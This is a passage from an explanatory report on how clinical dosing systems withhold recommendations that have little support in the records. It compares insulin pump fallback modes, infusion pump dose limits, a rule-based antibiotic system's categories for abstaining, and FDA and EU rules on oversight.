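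Both trials also excluded many of the patients for whom records are likely to be sparse. Neither enrolled people with acute complications of diabetes, very high body mass or planned surgery, and Ying and colleagues also excluded those with severe heart, liver or kidney disease. These exclusions work like an abstention rule that the researchers applied by hand before treatment began. A hospital that used such a system for every inpatient would lose that protection unless it built the same limits into the software.

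### Abstaining compared with always answering

Jabbour and colleagues compared a system that abstains with one that always answers, but they used written cases and yes-or-no treatment decisions. Neither insulin trial made this comparison. The RL-DITR trial had no control group, and in the iNCDSS trial senior physicians set the control group's doses. In both trials, physicians, rather than the system, decided when to set a recommendation aside.

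Such a trial would be hard to run by comparing harm rates across all patients, because the two systems differ only when one of them abstains. Suppose it abstains for 5 per cent of patients, that 10 per cent of those patients come to harm if the clinician sees the recommended dose, and that withholding the recommendation halves the harm. If every other patient has a 5 per cent risk with either system, the overall rates are 5.25 and 5.00 per cent. A trial would need about 122,000 patients in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

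Researchers could instead run the system on everyone and randomise only when it is about to abstain, showing the dose to half of the clinicians and withholding it from the rest. The trial would then compare rates of 10 and 5 per cent, which requires about 430 patients in each group. The system would have to run on roughly 17,000 patients to find them. This design raises an ethical problem because half of the clinicians would see a dose that the system would normally hide. The trial would therefore need a separate limit to keep extreme doses off the screen.

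## Dosing devices in use and the rules that bind them

Many dosing devices in use have limits that keep extreme doses from reaching patients, and some return to a preset dose when they lose contact with a sensor. These safeguards are based on knowledge of the drug, hospital policy or equipment checks, rather than on how many similar patients have received the dose. Regulators focus on the same kinds of problem, so a device can meet their requirements and still recommend a dose that almost no records support.

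### Insulin pumps that return to a preset rate

Omnipod 5 is a wearable insulin pump that works with a glucose sensor. Every five minutes, its algorithm can raise, lower or pause insulin based on its prediction of glucose an hour ahead. According to Omnipod's caregiver guide, the system always pauses insulin when glucose is below 60 mg/dL. This limit comes from pharmacology, because more insulin would lower glucose further.

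Another limit applies when the pump lacks sensor data. After 20 minutes without data, or while a new sensor warms up, the pump enters a limited mode and gives no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin, a steady background dose, according to a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) file reproduced by Innolitics. Full automatic dosing resumes when a valid reading arrives. The pump also has a manual mode with the algorithm switched off, according to FDA (2025).

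Switching to a preset rate can be safer than continuing the current one. If the sensor fails after the algorithm has tripled the background rate for a large meal, continuing at that rate could cause dangerously low glucose, whereas the limited mode returns to the ordinary rate or less. But the ordinary rate may also be too high if glucose is already falling, and the automatic pause at 60 mg/dL cannot work without a sensor reading.

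Some insulin controllers only suspend and resume the infusion at specified glucose thresholds, which is how FDA's *Product Classification* defines them. FDA's *510(k) Clearance Letter* (2026) covers Medtronic's predictive low-glucose software, which has no screen of its own, so its alerts appear on the pump or in a phone app. Pausing insulin is also a dosing decision, since a person with type 1 diabetes who goes too long without insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

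The time a pump spends in fallback mode matters as much as how it doses in that mode. If a sensor lost contact for one two-hour stretch each day, a pump with a 20-minute trigger would spend 100 minutes, or 7 per cent of the day, in fallback. Manufacturers should be able to calculate the real figure, because FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) requires these controllers to store a record of each loss of communication. The labelling must describe the device's clinical performance and safety, including events such as severe low glucose, but the rule does not mention time spent in fallback.

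### Soft limits, hard limits and minimum data

Many hospital infusion pumps contain a drug library, which lists the lowest and highest rates the hospital accepts for each drug, often separately for each type of ward. If a nurse enters a rate beyond a *soft limit*, the pump shows a warning that the nurse can override. If the rate is beyond a *hard limit*, the pump will not start until the nurse enters a different rate. Pharmacists and clinicians set these limits from pharmacology and local policy. The limits work well against typing errors, such as entering 50 units an hour instead of 5.0.

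Override rates are hard to interpret. If nurses override nearly every warning for a drug, the soft limit may be too low for that ward's patients, or the nurses may have stopped reading the warnings. A hospital would have to review the overridden doses to find out which. The same problem would arise if a learned system warned about poorly supported doses and let clinicians override the warnings.

Insulin-titration software recommends changes to a patient's regular insulin settings, using glucose readings and other data. FDA (2018) lists erroneous or extreme dose changes among the software's risks. The regulation, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires manufacturers to state how long the software must collect data, and how many data points it needs, to make accurate recommendations. A manufacturer can build that minimum into the software so that it withholds advice until it has enough data.

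This data check differs from a support check because it counts readings from the patient who needs the advice. Two weeks of complete glucose readings can show that the patient's glucose rises every night, but not how similar patients responded to a dose this patient has never taken.

### An antibiotic system with named reasons for silence

Most of these devices withhold advice in response to a problem. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which abstaining is one of two normal results. The system is for choosing antibiotics before laboratory tests have identified the infection, and it either recommends a class of antibiotic or abstains and gives the reason. It does not learn from records or calculate probabilities, and the same inputs always give the same output.

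The system first checks that the required information is present and consistent. It then uses clinical rules to identify candidate antibiotic classes, and a separate set of rules to determine whether it may recommend any of them. This second set favours narrow-spectrum antibiotics, which act on fewer kinds of bacteria, and blocks broader ones unless there is an explicit justification. Because the two sets are separate, a hospital can update its clinical advice without changing the conditions for abstaining.

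Every abstention belongs to one of five categories. The examples in the table are invented.

| Category | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing inputs | Required information is absent | No kidney function result |
| Unknown or unquantified risk | The rules cannot assess a risk factor | Recent hospital care in a country with unknown resistance rates |
| Conflicting signals | The inputs trigger incompatible rules | A recorded penicillin allergy, but a recent course of penicillin without a reaction |
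| Explicit exclusion | The system does not advise on this type of case | Pregnancy |
| Conservative ambiguity | Uncertainty remains although the other conditions are met | Symptoms that fit two infections with different treatments |

When a device gives its reason for abstaining, the clinician knows what to do next, such as ordering a blood test if the kidney function value is missing or consulting a specialist if the patient falls under an exclusion. Giving the reason might also keep clinicians from reading an abstention as a sign that no treatment is needed, but nobody has tested that in this setting.

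The categories can overlap, although Gárate and colleagues describe them as non-overlapping. A pregnant patient with no kidney result fits two of them, so the designer has to decide which one takes priority. "Conservative ambiguity" is also difficult for a system with fixed rules, because someone must specify in advance exactly which uncertainties count.

The design deliberately has no fallback recommendation, so a default antibiotic can't be mistaken for one selected for the patient. But a patient with a serious infection may need an antibiotic within hours, and the framework does not cover how the system fits into clinical work. A hospital would have to decide who takes over when the system abstains, and how quickly.

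The proposed test uses a fixed set of synthetic cases, each with an expected result. The main measure is how often the system recommends or abstains as expected. A perfect score would show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules are right or that patients benefit. Gárate and colleagues, who used no patient data, state this limit clearly.

None of the five categories depends on the number of comparable records, which makes sense because the system does not learn from them. A learned dosing system could add "too few comparable records" as a sixth category and use one of the statistical triggers to decide when it applies.

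### Fallback after a fault

A physiologic closed-loop device measures the patient, calculates a dose and delivers it automatically. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) covers such devices for insulin, anaesthesia, oxygen, fluids and blood-pressure drugs. Its recommendations are not legally binding. It defines fallback as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault. The definition comes from IEC 60601-1-10, an international standard for these controllers, and FDA refers manufacturers to that standard for fallback.

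If a sensor disconnects, the device can alert the user and keep delivering the drug at a predetermined rate. FDA recommends that it also show how much drug it has given, why it changed mode and how to fix the problem. When automatic dosing resumes, the device should prompt the user to enter any doses they gave in the meantime, because it could otherwise underestimate the amount of drug already in the body. Designers should also allow for the time a user needs to respond.

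A fallback that depends on detecting a fault would not start when a recommendation is unsupported but the equipment is working correctly. The sensor can be accurate, the pump can deliver the intended amount and the software can run as designed, even though only one similar patient in the logged data received the recommended dose.

FDA also recommends limits, based on pharmacology, on the dose, how fast it changes and the total given over time, including drug the body has not yet responded to. Manufacturers should explain how the device keeps to the drug's labelling, such as its maximum rate. Automation can also mask a patient's deterioration, because a device that keeps raising a vasopressor dose can hold blood pressure steady, so the blood-pressure alarm never sounds. FDA therefore recommends that the device warn the user when, for instance, it has been running at its maximum rate for longer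 than expected without reaching its target.

The guidance recommends that manufacturers describe how they trained the algorithm and how the patients in the data represent the intended users, though it is not meant to give specific advice on machine learning. This checks the data set as a whole before the device is sold. A data set can represent intensive-care patients well overall and still include only one patient who received a particular dose in a particular condition.

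### Requirements for glucose controllers

The special controls for automated glucose controllers are legally binding. They grew out of FDA's review of Tandem Diabetes Care's Control-IQ controller. Manufacturers must show that treatment stays safe when devices lose contact and when they reconnect. The controller must also keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds. This should protect against an impossible glucose value, but an unusual patient's measurements can each be within bounds and still form a combination absent from the records.

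One FDA requirement resembles a support rule because it makes lack of evidence a reason to withhold the device from a whole group of patients. The labelling must warn against use in children, except to the extent that clinical data or other information show that the device is safe for them. The requirement does not apply to individual recommendations, so an adult whose condition is rare in the data gets automatic dosing like any other adult.

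### Advice that a clinician can check

Different rules apply when software only advises a clinician. Under US law, such software is not a medical device if it meets four criteria, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. One criterion is that the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. FDA does not consider such review possible for critical, time-sensitive decisions, so software that advises on vasopressors in septic shock would probably count as a device. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids can be exempt.

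FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements on software that recommends one specific antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. But urgent use could rule out this exception, and Gárate and colleagues describe choosing an antibiotic before test results are available as time-sensitive.

For exempt software, FDA recommends showing the clinician any missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. The software or its labelling should also describe the data behind the advice, including patient groups for whom its performance is untested. In one of FDA's examples, software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies fails the review criterion partly because it does not identify the studies that most closely match the patient.

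This comes close to requiring evidence of support for each patient. In the 200-patient example, the software would have to tell the clinician that only one similar patient had received the high dose. Software that fails the criterion can still give its advice, but it becomes subject to regulation as a device.

FDA also recognises that people may fail to act because an automated system has not prompted them, which may explain the missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. The guidance has no advice on how to word an abstention to prevent this mistake.

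The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems, which includes understanding a system's limitations, watching for signs that it is not working properly, guarding against relying on it too much, and overriding or stopping it. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The oversight duty relies on a person to reject bad advice, which is hard if nothing on the screen shows that the advice is poorly supported.

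None of these American or European requirements obliges a system to check, before each recommendation, whether enough comparable patients received the dose.

### Inside the limit but outside the records

A pump's dose limit can allow a dose that a support rule rejects, or block one that the rule accepts. In an invented example, a hospital limits insulin to 10 units an hour, and the support rule requires at least ten comparable records.

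| Insulin rate | Comparable records | Hard limit | Support rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units an hour | 400 | Allows | Allows |
| 8 units an hour | 1 | Allows | Withholds |
| 12 units an hour | 40 | Blocks | Allows |
| 50 units an hour | 0 | Blocks | Withholds |

A rate of 8 units is ordinary for some patients, so a limit for the whole ward has to allow it, even though there is only one record for this kind of patient. Kalimouttou and colleagues' vasopressin policy raises the same problem with real data, because it recommends starting the drug early. A pump that checks only the rate would accept the usual rate however early the drug started.

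The two rules disagree the other way on the rate of 12 units, which the hard limit forbids but a support rule would accept because it is common. The 40 records may come from patients with severe insulin resistance who needed that much, in which case the hard limit is too strict for them. The records may also reflect a habit of giving too much insulin, which the support rule would allow. The 10-unit cap in GLUCOSE involves the same trade-off.

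Pharmacology can also justify a limit where there are no records. If the kidneys clear a drug, a pharmacist can set a lower maximum for patients with kidney failure before any of them has received it. A support rule relies only on records, so without them it can only withhold the dose. But a dose below a pharmacological maximum is not necessarily beneficial, and outcome records can help show whether it is if confounding is controlled.

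A hospital can therefore use both, with the hard limit blocking doses that are dangerous for anyone and the support rule withholding recommendations that have too few comparable records. FDA already recommends that closed-loop devices start automatic dosing only when the algorithm has enough information about the patient, so a manufacturer could make adequate support one of the conditions for starting and continuing. FDA also recommends logging every change of mode and every clinician intervention, and that log would show how often the system handed back control and what clinicians did next.
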